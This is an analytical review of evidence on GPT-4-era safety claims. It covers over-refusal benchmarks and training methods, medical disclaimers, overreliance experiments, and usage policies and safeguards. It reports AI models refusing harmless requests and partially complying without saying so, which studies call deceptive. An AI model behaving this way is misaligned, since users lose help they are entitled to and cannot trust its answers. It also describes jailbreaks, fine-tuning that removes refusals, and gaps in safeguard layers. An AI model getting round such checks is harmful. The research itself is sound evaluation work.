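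This penalty disappears only when the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. When a request is harmless, a refusal is the worse answer, so the weights have to lower its score.

The researchers compared three ways of training a model about as large as GPT-4 but with far less varied data. Team members judged the answers without knowing which model had written them. The test had 283 harmless requests and 70 that the models should refuse.

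| Training | Answers free of forbidden content | Harmless requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| For helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| With human safety rankings | 100% | 84.7% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Even after the researchers corrected the human rankings, the model trained on them refused about 15% of harmless requests. Training with rules reduced this to 3% but made the model somewhat less safe. The table understates this loss of safety because most of the requests in it were harmless. On 790 unsafe requests from real conversations, an automated check found forbidden content in about 4% of answers from the model trained with rules, compared with 0.2% from the model trained on human rankings and 31% from the model trained only to be helpful.

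The rules made the tradeoff between safety and over-refusal much less severe but didn't remove it. Changing the ratio of forbidden to harmless prompts in training still moved the model towards either unsafe answers or over-refusal. More capable graders reduced over-refusal, presumably because they were better at telling forbidden requests from harmless ones.

### What GPT-4 refused

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023) published *XSTEST*, the first systematic test for needless refusals, which they called exaggerated safety. Paul Röttger had also been one of OpenAI's red teamers for GPT-4, a role that mostly involves looking for harmful answers instead.

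It consists of 250 harmless questions that share words with dangerous ones, 25 in each of ten groups. Some use a word with two meanings, such as a can of coke, or a figure of speech, such as killing time at an airport. Others are about violence in a video game, definitions or historical events. Two groups contain nonsensical questions about discrimination, such as why white grapes should not have children. The last two cover information that would be private for an ordinary person but is about a public body, a public figure or a fictional character.

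The researchers also wrote 200 unsafe questions by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. Without these, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. They read every response themselves and distinguished full refusals from partial ones, in which a model objects but still gives some kind of answer.

| Model | Harmless: full refusal | Harmless: partial refusal | Unsafe: full answer |
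|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 0.5% |
| Llama 2, original system message | 38% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Llama 2, no system message | 14% | 15.6% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, no system message | 0.8% | 0.8% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B, safety system message | 9.6% | 9.2% | 3.5% |

Of the models tested, GPT-4 best balanced refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. Much of its lead over Llama 2, an open model from Meta, was due to the system message Meta originally recommended for Llama 2. Removing that message cut Llama 2's full refusals of harmless requests from 38% to 14%. Mistral 7B, a small open model, refused almost no harmless requests, but only because it refused few requests of any kind.

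Thirteen of GPT-4's 16 full refusals were in the group of questions about fictional characters, such as one asking for James Bond's social security number. GPT-4 handled this group inconsistently. It answered that the cartoon cat Garfield had no immigration status, but it refused about half of the group's questions outright, usually in a single curt sentence. It also declined to give public contact addresses for organisations such as Britain's National Health Service.

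Röttger and colleagues attributed such failures to "lexical overfitting", meaning that a model reacts to certain words instead of the meaning of the whole question. If "killing" appears mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, the model may learn to refuse any request containing the word. The researchers could not inspect the training data to confirm this. They also thought OpenAI might reasonably accept some silly refusals about fictional people in exchange for stricter protection of real ones.

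### What the test misses

GPT-4's overall score depends heavily on the choice of questions. Without the group about fictional characters, its rate of full refusals falls from 6.4% to 1.3%, or three questions in 225. The lower figure may be closer to what ordinary users experienced, since few people ask for details like James Bond's social security number. But the questions are all single English sentences with no earlier conversation, and real requests are often longer and more ambiguous. Röttger and colleagues warned that passing their test does not prove a strength, although failing it does reveal a weakness.

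The results also describe GPT-4 several months after its launch. Chen and colleagues had found that between March and June 2023 it stopped answering most opinion-survey questions, a change this test would not have detected.

*OR-Bench* (2024) addressed the problem of size by automatically generating prompts likely to trigger over-refusal. It also includes more ambiguous prompts, such as a shopkeeper asking which shoplifting methods to look out for, an example OpenAI had used before. The benchmark counts a refusal as a mistake if a safe and plausible answer was possible. But a shoplifter could ask the same question, so people may disagree about how much a good answer should reveal, whereas they would hardly disagree about how to answer a question on killing time at an airport.

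Automated grading, which large benchmarks need, can also distort the results. When Röttger and colleagues used a program to search for phrases common in refusals, it counted 13.2% of GPT-4's responses to harmless questions as refusals, compared with 8.4% when people graded them by hand. One response that the program counted as a refusal answered a question about how to dispose of a dead hamster, but began by saying sorry to hear about it.

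OpenAI later used the XSTest questions in its own evaluations. In the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI reported the following scores, where 1 means the model never refused a harmless request.

| Harmless requests | GPT-4o | o1 | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's standard set | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| XSTest | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Text combined with an image | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.31 |

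GPT-4.5 refused about 15% of the XSTest questions. That is nearly twice the 8.4% that Röttger and colleagues found for GPT-4, counting both full and partial refusals. OpenAI used an automated grader, which may explain some of the difference. Still, these scores are no evidence that OpenAI had reduced over-refusal in the two years since GPT-4's launch.

The results for images are much worse. GPT-4.5 refused more than two thirds of the harmless requests, while o1 refused only 4%. GPT-4.5 was slightly safer on the forbidden requests in that test, scoring 0.99 against o1's 0.96, but that small gain hardly justifies so many needless refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that teaching models to judge accurately which requests to refuse was "an ongoing challenge".

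### From refusals to safe completions

In August 2025, OpenAI changed the aim of its safety training. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company had been wrong to train models to comply or refuse based on what the user seemed to intend. That approach works badly for "dual-use" subjects such as biology and computer security, where the same question can come from a student or an attacker.

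The researchers illustrated this by asking OpenAI's o3 twice for the same technical details about setting off fireworks from a distance. It answered fully when the request read like an engineering problem, but refused when slightly different wording made the request sound more suspicious. Since both requests were for the same information, one of the responses had to be wrong.

The new method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, judges the answer instead. During reinforcement learning, each answer to a safety-related prompt receives

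reward = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its safety, both between 0 and 1. An answer can count as helpful by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and offering a safe alternative. Suppose that dangerous instructions score h = 1 and s = 0, a bare refusal scores h = 0.1 and s = 1, and a safe general overview scores h = 0.6 and s = 1. Their rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give the overview. With refusal training, a correct refusal would have earned the reward however little it helped the user. Multiplying also means that helpfulness cannot make up for a severe violation, as it could if the two scores were simply added.

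OpenAI also changed its policy on wrongdoing. The old policy was to refuse anything that sought, or too closely resembled, advice on how to commit it. The new policy depends on whether the answer would make harm meaningfully easier, so a model may describe car thieves' common methods in general terms. Yuan and colleagues called the older approach appropriate for GPT-4 at its launch. If so, some refusals that users found excessive were what OpenAI wanted at the time, and tests of over-refusal cannot distinguish them from mistakes in training.

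The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT use. They compared two experimental models that differed only in their safety training, then compared o3 with the reasoning version of GPT-5. GPT-5 scored nine percentage points higher than o3 on safety for dual-use prompts and ten points higher for malicious ones. Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policies, rated 90% of GPT-5's answers and 85% of o3's as safe. They found GPT-5 more helpful in 56% of comparisons and o3 more helpful in 32%.

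These results are less clear evidence about over-refusal. In the controlled comparison, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts but only slightly for harmless ones. The scale gave a bare refusal one point and a response with safety advice at least two, so a model could score higher on malicious prompts just by adding safety advice to its refusals. That helps users, but it doesn't show that the model answered harmless requests an older model would have refused.

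*ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes keeping refusals and the boundary between permitted and forbidden requests, but steering the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives.

### Fewer refusals, or less visible ones

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) is a study of refusals by researchers outside OpenAI. They collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages on subjects such as policing, religion and abortion, and repeatedly asked models to reproduce each page. Over the summer of 2025, GPT-4.1 refused 3.9% of the requests and GPT-5 refused 1.2%. The researchers took this as confirmation of OpenAI's claim that GPT-5 refused less.

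However, the stated reason for about 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals was the length of the text, compared with 5% for GPT-5. Without those refusals, both models' refusal rates fall to just over 1%. If the stated reasons are accurate, GPT-5 refused to copy long passages less often than GPT-4.1 but refused to repeat sensitive ones almost as often. That is a big assumption, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of pages that were longer than one it had called too long.

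Dai and colleagues also saw sudden changes that OpenAI had not announced. GPT-4.1 went from refusing 20% of pages about Israel's global image to refusing 60% in two weeks. GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20% in early September, though that was only two pages. When the researchers sent GPT-4.1 the page titled "Abortion" another 100 times, it explicitly refused 88 times. They could not tell whether OpenAI had changed its policy or something else had caused the changes.

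The count for GPT-5 leaves out what the researchers called non-explicit refusals, in which the model might summarise a page instead of repeating it, remove the graphic parts, or start copying and then stop. OpenAI wants its models to offer such partial help, but Dai and colleagues considered it deceptive when a model appears to comply and doesn't. A partial answer is usually more useful than a bare refusal, but users who don't know that something is missing can't look for it elsewhere. Leaving these responses out of the count also makes falling refusal rates a less reliable sign that over-caution is declining.

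In 2026, some of the clearest signs of over-refusal came from specialised fields where the risks of misuse had grown. GPT-6 Astra's newest safeguards blocked more harmless biology requests than earlier ones had, and Fable 5's did the same in programming. These restrictions affect biologists and programmers much more than people asking everyday questions. Some come from separate classifiers, so GPT-4's training methods could not have fixed them.

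### Did the caveats disappear?

Hedging needs separate evidence because a model can answer every question and still surround each answer with warnings. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) measured one common form of hedging in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. In early 2025, they put 500 medical questions based on common internet searches to models that five companies had released since 2022, asking each question three times. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not replace one.

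Such disclaimers appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model listed under 2022. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Disclaimers appeared in 16.5% of GPT-4's answers and none of GPT-4.5's.

The decline was uneven. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, gave disclaimers in 57.2% of its answers, far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. Companies evidently made different choices, and the smooth trend in the yearly averages depends partly on which models the researchers included. Among OpenAI's models, though, the decline was steep. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to interpret mammograms, the May 2024 version gave a disclaimer 11.7% of the time, the August version 1.7% and the November version never.

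*Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted advice to see a doctor, which Sharma and colleagues did not, and its results look very different. In July 2025, the researchers gave 227 real questions from patients with undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o and one model from each of three other companies. Of the 908 answers, 97% recommended consulting a professional, at least if the symptoms continued or got worse. The models gave more urgent advice for more urgent cases.

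These two studies are compatible, because a model can tell someone to see a doctor without mentioning that it isn't one. The patients in the second study also described symptoms and wanted a diagnosis, and such requests call for a referral more often than typical internet searches do.

Smaller studies also suggest that some chatbots still give explicit disclaimers. *Comparison of ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 in the Management of Ophthalmological Emergencies* reports many answers in which the models stated that they were not physicians. *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy* found that medical disclaimers were frequent but varied with the chatbot and the date. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a test on back pain, ChatGPT 5 included a health disclaimer in all 25 of its answers to written questions but in none of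 its five answers about images. The missing warnings are worrying because users may be especially unable to spot errors about medical images.

The excessive hedging that OpenAI admitted has only partly given way to too little hedging. Several newer models seldom or never state their limitations when interpreting medical images, and some rarely do so when answering common health questions. But GPT-4o still showed what looks much like the excessive caution of 2023. It told most patients with low-urgency symptoms to see a professional, even though the researchers judged that online advice would have been enough at first.

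The number of caveats also reveals little about whether they appear where users need them. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, GPT-4 added disclaimers to 43.7% of its answers about mental health but to none of its answers about drug interactions, where a mistake can be dangerous. In the study of eye emergencies, DeepSeek R1's disclaimers had almost no linear correlation with how often its answers were potentially harmful, so using them to decide which answers to check would have worked little better than choosing at random.

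## Did people rely on GPT-4 too much?

In some situations they did. Management consultants who used GPT-4 on a problem it tended to get wrong did worse than consultants who worked without it, and school students who practised maths with it scored lower in a later exam. But people can also use a model too little. Doctors with access to GPT-4 diagnosed cases hardly any better than doctors without it, although the model scored much higher than either group when researchers tested it on its own.

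Later evidence gives less support to OpenAI's warning that GPT-4's hedging could make people trust it too much. In the most relevant experiment, people who saw simple expressions of doubt followed the AI less often and gave more correct answers.

In the system card, OpenAI made six testable claims about overreliance. These claims concern people's trust in a model's answers, not emotional dependence on a chatbot.

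| Claim in the system card | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| People miss errors in convincing answers | Good, including for GPT-4 |
| Overreliance grows with capability and reach | Indirect only |
| Dependence hinders new skills or erodes old ones | Good for learning when students just ask for answers; thin for the loss of existing skills |
| Hedging may make people trust a model too much | Mostly against, for plain verbal hedges; mixed for other ways of showing doubt |
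| People stop noticing caveats over time | Little or none |
| Prevention depends especially on developers | Good, but from few experiments |

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) explains that researchers distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. Relying on a model is a mistake only when the model is wrong. To measure overreliance, an experimenter therefore has to know which of the model's answers were wrong and how people would have done without its help.

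### Convincing mistakes

The best-known experiment with GPT-4 is *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which first circulated in 2023 and appeared in a journal in 2026. It involved 758 management consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. They used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, almost certainly still the launch version.

About half of the consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the right answer. The researchers designed the task so that GPT-4 would reach the wrong conclusion if someone simply gave it the instructions and materials.

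One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and a third had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it effectively.

| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence and persuasiveness (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and guidance | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The graders who rated persuasiveness did not know the right answer, and they preferred recommendations written with GPT-4 even when these were wrong. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 1.4 to 1.8 points higher than wrong ones written without it, after adjusting for differences between the consultants. A manager would therefore have had more trouble spotting the mistakes, which is the danger OpenAI had warned about.

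Lack of expertise, which OpenAI gave as one reason people miss errors, is unlikely to be the cause here, since most consultants without AI solved the problem. Those with GPT-4 also spent less time on it, which suggests they examined the evidence less carefully.

The guidance did not help and may have made things worse, though the difference between the two GPT-4 groups could be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08).

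The researchers chose this single task because GPT-4 did badly on it. The result shows what can happen when people use the model for the wrong problem, but not how often they do. The other consultants worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with the model completed 12.2% more tasks, worked about 25% faster and produced better work than those without it. The two assignments were meant to be about equally hard for a person, so consultants had no obvious way to tell which one GPT-4 could handle.

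In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) found a similar effect among members of the public. They asked 404 people in the United States yes-or-no medical questions that most laypeople could not answer from memory. Some participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. These answers came from Copilot in Bing, an assistant Microsoft built with GPT-4, and the researchers chose questions so that half of the AI's answers were wrong.

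People without the AI answered 74.2% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.9% for people who saw its answers without any hedging. Everyone could look things up, but people without the AI said they had based 93% of their answers on their own internet searches, while those with it said so for only 19%. An AI that was right more than half the time might well have improved their scores, but the experiment shows how readily people can accept an AI's answer instead of searching for themselves.

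People may also overstate how much they check. Participants who saw the AI's answers reported using its linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but clicked on a link for only about a third. Some seem to have counted reading a link's title as using the source. One participant assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title agreed with it.

It is harder to find out whether people check answers in everyday use. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* notes that conversation records show what users type next but little about what they believe or decide. A user who says nothing may have accepted the answer, looked it up elsewhere or ignored it. The paper also cites experiments in which access to sources helped people identify wrong answers, and others in which citations increased trust even when they barely supported the answer.

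### Invented court citations

Outside experiments, the clearest examples of people trusting false answers come from court cases. In 2023, a lawyer in the New York case *Mata v. Avianca* submitted a brief citing judicial opinions that ChatGPT had made up. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and believed its false answer that it was. OpenAI had warned in the system card that GPT-4 tended to "double-down on incorrect information."

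The lawyer in this case filed the brief on 1 March 2023, two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4, so the case is not evidence about that model.

By the end of 2025, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin listed more than 500 cases of invented citations, including filings by lawyers and by people representing themselves. The problem thus continued long after early 2023, but the count doesn't show how common it is, because it leaves out invented citations that no court noticed and nobody knows how many filings people have prepared with AI. Court decisions also seldom identify the exact model, so there is no reliable way to estimate GPT-4's share.

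OpenAI's explanation, that mistakes would become harder to detect, doesn't fit these cases well. Anyone with access to a good legal database can usually find out within minutes whether a case exists. The lawyers had the expertise to catch the errors but did not check properly, or checked by asking the same chatbot.

### Doctors who gained little from GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found what may be the opposite problem, that doctors relied on GPT-4 too little. In late 2023, they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. All could use their normal reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. The researchers awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps.

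Doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it. Given the statistical uncertainty, the effect of having GPT-4 could be anywhere from a loss of four percentage points to a gain of eight. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4, as *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out. Some doctors may have stuck to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions, while others may never have received good advice. The researchers had refined their prompt for GPT-4 over several rounds, whereas the doctors wrote their own. Nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used such a model at most once.

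GPT-4's score also doesn't mean that it could replace the doctors, because people had already collected and summarised the relevant facts about each patient, which is a large part of a doctor's work.

GPT-4 was more helpful on other medical questions. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a trial in which 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored higher than those with only their normal references.

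In the system card, OpenAI wrote that it had changed the model to address the risk of underreliance as well as overreliance. But it did not define underreliance or explain how it might arise, and almost all of its advice was about preventing people from trusting the model too much. A developer who followed that advice by adding more warnings could make underreliance worse.

### Would better models make the problem worse?

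OpenAI's prediction that overreliance would grow with capability and reach combines several quantities that can move in different directions. The number of errors that people accept from a model is

accepted errors = N × e × a

where N is the number of answers people receive, e is the share that are wrong, and a is the share of wrong answers that people accept. OpenAI expected a to rise as errors became harder to spot and trust grew. But a more capable model should also have a lower e. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4-launch scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false statements about the world, and 29 points higher at not adding made-up information when it was supposed to use only a given text.

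Suppose a new model's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, while the share of errors that users accept rises from 40% to 80%. Users would then accept four errors per 100 answers instead of eight, although they would be twice as likely to miss any given error. OpenAI could be right that overreliance grows with capability even if better models mislead each user less often.

*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. With so many users, the total number of errors they accept could rise even if the number per answer fell.

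Some indirect evidence supports OpenAI's claim that people accept more errors when the errors are harder to detect. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also describes a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals, in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision about ten times as likely, while wrong advice made the professionals less accurate than they were without AI.

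However, a task being hard to check is different from a model being more capable. The experiment with consultants cannot show whether people accept mistakes more often from stronger models, because everyone with AI used GPT-4. A direct test would show people mistakes by weaker and stronger models and compare how often they accepted them.

### Learning less and losing skills

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested GPT-4's effect on new skills with nearly 1,000 maths students.

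*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the experiment took place at a Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher explained a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. Another used "GPT Base", which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. A third used "GPT Tutor", which had the same interface but hidden instructions to give step-by-step hints instead of answers.

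| Group | Practice grades, compared with no AI | Exam grades, compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Most students with GPT Base asked for the answer and copied it, even though its answers were right only 51% of the time. They wrongly believed they had learned as much as the other students. Those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than students without AI, but had only matched them.

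Unlike GPT Base, GPT Tutor gave hints and had the correct solutions, which the researchers supplied so that it would not make up wrong ones. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the harm came from copying and how much from practising with wrong answers. A later, more accurate chatbot would fix the problem of wrong answers but could make copying even more tempting.

Contractor and Reyes found a more favourable result with 211 American undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any generative AI tool and had access to a ChatGPT account with GPT-4o. On a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, these students scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the other half, who averaged about 56%. They were still 5.1 points ahead a week later, on another test taken without AI.

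How the students used AI seems to explain much of the contrast with the Turkish school. About half of the undergraduates who used it mainly worked with it, for example by asking it to explain ideas, and their higher test scores lasted. About a third had it do the work for them. Their essays were better at first, but that advantage disappeared when they had to write without AI. However, students chose how to use it, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. The gains also tended to be larger among students with better grades, which suggests AI could widen the gap between strong and weak students.

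There is less evidence that people lose skills they already have. Contractor and Reyes cite Budzyń and colleagues (2025), who found signs of declining skill among endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) after they routinely worked with AI. But that AI helped doctors find growths in images and was not a chatbot like GPT-4. Contractor and Reyes also cite Shen and Tamkin (2026), who found that software engineers scored substantially worse on an unaided test if they had learned an unfamiliar programming library with an AI assistant. Like the Turkish students, those engineers failed to learn something new rather than losing an old skill.

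These experiments lasted a few weeks at most. Losing a skill through disuse could take months or years, so the experiments are poor tests of OpenAI's warning about long-term dependence.

### Does hedging create false trust?

The system card cites sources for many of its claims but not for the "early studies" behind its warning about hedging, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the studies since. Kim and colleagues reviewed the research in 2024 and found little work on how people respond when a language model expresses doubt. They named a few experiments, none from OpenAI.

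The researchers tested this directly in an experiment. For half of the questions, some participants saw an answer that began with a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", and others saw an impersonal one, such as "It's not clear, but". The rest of each answer stayed the same.

| What people saw | Same answer as the AI | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
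| AI with first-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less often, and their accuracy rose almost to the level of people who had no AI. An exploratory analysis suggested that they improved because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers. They also had less confidence in the AI and less desire to use it, which is the opposite of what we would expect if seeming humble made the AI more trusted. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects, which could be due to chance.

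Hedging some answers could still make people trust the unhedged ones too much, as OpenAI had feared. One participant assumed that the AI was usually correct when it seemed confident.

The overall results show no clear sign that seeing hedges on some answers made people agree more with the unhedged ones. People agreed with 80.9% of unhedged answers if they never saw a hedge, 84.7% if they sometimes saw impersonal hedges, and 79.5% if they sometimes saw first-person hedges. These differences are small, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether they could be due to chance.

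The experiment was also unusually favourable to hedging, because half of the AI's answers were wrong and almost anything that made people doubt them was likely to help. The researchers added hedges at random, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was correct. With a model that is right 95% of the time, random hedges might instead make people reject correct answers.

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared ways of showing an AI's uncertainty, gives OpenAI's claim some support. When the display marked uncertainty in individual tokens (words or parts of words), people agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at detecting its errors. When it marked uncertainty in the relationships stated in an answer, people clicked on fewer links and did fewer web searches. They also reported relying more on the AI, including on its uncertainty information, but did not agree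 with it more.

This is close to what OpenAI feared, because people seem to have treated the AI's own estimate of its reliability as a substitute for checking. But these displays differ from GPT-4's verbal hedges, so OpenAI's claim is probably too broad. Expressions of doubt can make people more or less careful depending on their form, and a developer has to test the exact wording or display to learn its effect.

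Participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues answered only eight questions in about 20 minutes, so the experiment could not show whether a warning that works on the first day still works after months of use. This is now harder to study because newer models give fewer medical disclaimers.

### The model, the product or the user?

Overreliance has causes in all three, but researchers have shown the effect of the product most clearly. GPT Base and GPT Tutor used the same model, but students who used GPT Tutor avoided most of the harm. Kim and colleagues likewise changed people's behavior by altering only the first few words of an answer.

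A more accurate model would make some overreliance less harmful. If GPT-4 had given the consultants the right answer, copying it would not have harmed their client. But a student who copies a correct solution may still learn nothing from it, so greater accuracy would not solve every problem that OpenAI included under overreliance.

Users can also do better, though it is unclear how best to train them. The consultants received guidance on using GPT-4 effectively, which may have increased their confidence in it more than their ability to spot its errors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI when they are trained to use it or when it is part of a workflow designed for collaboration.

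The school experiment supports OpenAI's view that prevention depends especially on developers. But OpenAI itself develops ChatGPT, the product that GPT Base imitated. OpenAI has a harder task than the researchers, who knew in advance what the students would ask and so could give GPT Tutor the correct solution to every problem. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that guides students with questions and hints, but students who just want the answer can switch it off.

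## Did usage policies and monitoring make up for a brittle model?

OpenAI's policies and monitoring caught some of the misuse that GPT-4's training let through, but the company has not published figures showing how much. Since 2025, classifiers placed around newer models have blocked most attacks in published tests. Account bans have been less reliable, because people come back under new accounts. In the most serious known case, OpenAI banned a user eight months before that person committed a mass shooting, but did not tell the police.

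### What training left in the model

OpenAI admitted that harmful capabilities stay latent in the model after fine-tuning, and it based its case for safeguards outside the model on this. If they do, some harmful requests will get past the model's refusals, and OpenAI has to catch them with policies, classifiers, monitoring and bans.

Later evidence supports the claim about latent capabilities. Zhu and colleagues showed that the best jailbreaks recover nearly all of a strong model's scientific accuracy, which would be impossible if safety training had erased the knowledge.

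Custom fine-tuning, in which customers train a model further on their own examples, supports the same conclusion. OpenAI excluded it from the system card's scope, then began offering it for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023 and for GPT-4o a year later. Researchers found that this could make a model answer requests it had previously refused, sometimes even when the customer's examples were harmless. Harmless examples cannot have taught the model anything dangerous, so it must already have had the dangerous knowledge.

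When OpenAI launched its fine-tuning service, it screened customers' training examples with its Moderation API, a classifier, and with a second system based on GPT-4. By the time it offered GPT-4o for fine-tuning, it was also running automated safety tests on the fine-tuned models and monitoring their use. Those later checks matter because screening cannot reveal damage done by examples that look innocent.

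A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. For GPT-4, OpenAI described filtering only erotic text. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reports filtering training data for hateful content, violence and information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as erotic text, but says that filtering cannot deal with harms that depend on context. Much of the information that would help an attacker also helps a chemistry student, so removing it would make the model less useful to both.

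### What the other safeguards could see in 2023

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), updated a month before GPT-4's release, set out what customers could not do. If OpenAI discovered a violation, it might ask the customer to change the product, and it could suspend or close the account for repeated or serious violations. The policies gave OpenAI grounds to act, but it needed other means to detect violations.

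Classifiers, some based on machine learning and some on fixed rules, flagged text that might break the policies. Human reviewers checked that the classifiers were blocking the right material and studied how people used the models. OpenAI also investigated unusual patterns in API traffic to learn about new kinds of abuse. It could warn users who repeatedly sent forbidden requests, suspend them temporarily or, in severe cases, ban them.

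OpenAI used GPT-4 to help build the classifiers. It gave the model a draft content policy and test examples to label. When GPT-4 got a label wrong, the mistake could reveal a gap in the policy, which staff could then fix. GPT-4 also labelled examples for training other classifiers. OpenAI warned that classifiers can cause harm if they are biased about whose writing they flag.

Each safeguard had a blind spot.

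| Safeguard | What it contributed | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policies | Grounds for action | Violations that nobody noticed |
| Content classifiers | Fast checks of large amounts of text | Disguised requests, and innocent-looking text with a harmful purpose |
| Human review | Judgement about difficult cases | Conversations that nothing had flagged |
| Traffic monitoring | Patterns across many requests | Misuse that resembled ordinary use |
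| Bans | An end to one account's access | The same person with a new account |

Warnings and bans also come too late to take back an answer, which matters far more if the answer was working instructions for a weapon than if it was a hateful joke. *OpenAI APIデータ利用ポリシー 日本語訳*, a Japanese translation that reproduces the English original, shows that from 1 March 2023 OpenAI kept API data for at most 30 days to monitor misuse, unless the law required longer. The limit protected customers' privacy but made slow or old abuse harder to investigate.

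How much these safeguards added to GPT-4's training depends on how often both failed together:

attacks that succeed = (share the model answers) × (share of those answers that the other safeguards miss)

Suppose a model answers 10% of attacks and the other safeguards miss 10% of those answers. Then 1% of attacks succeed. But a disguised request that gets past the model may also get past a classifier. If the safeguards miss 80% of the answers instead, 8% of attacks succeed, and the extra layers achieve little. OpenAI did not publish how often GPT-4 answered attacks or how often its other safeguards missed those answers.

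### One image model in two products

A dispute over OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 3 allows a rough comparison of two sets of safeguards around the same model. OpenAI built DALL·E 3 into ChatGPT, and Microsoft used it in its own image tool, later called Copilot Designer.

In ChatGPT, a request for an image went to GPT-4 before it reached DALL·E 3. GPT-4 could refuse the request, and classifiers and blocklists checked the text. GPT-4 then rewrote the request, for example to remove the names of public figures. Another classifier checked the finished image before the user saw it. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) explains that checking the text was not enough because people can describe a forbidden image in innocent words.

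The image classifier made mistakes too. After OpenAI improved the classifier, it recognised 93.9% of the sexual images in a set from an early trial, up from 73.5%. On another set, the share of acceptable images that it wrongly flagged fell from 22.3% to 10.4%. On 64 difficult images, many of them offensive only in one small area, the share it recognised rose from 1.6% to 78.1%.

Shane Jones, a software engineering lead at Microsoft, told his employer on 1 December 2023 that he had found a way past DALL·E 3's safeguards. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, where he reported the problem on 9 December. He heard nothing, and five days later he published a letter urging OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Both companies told GeekWire that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their safety systems.

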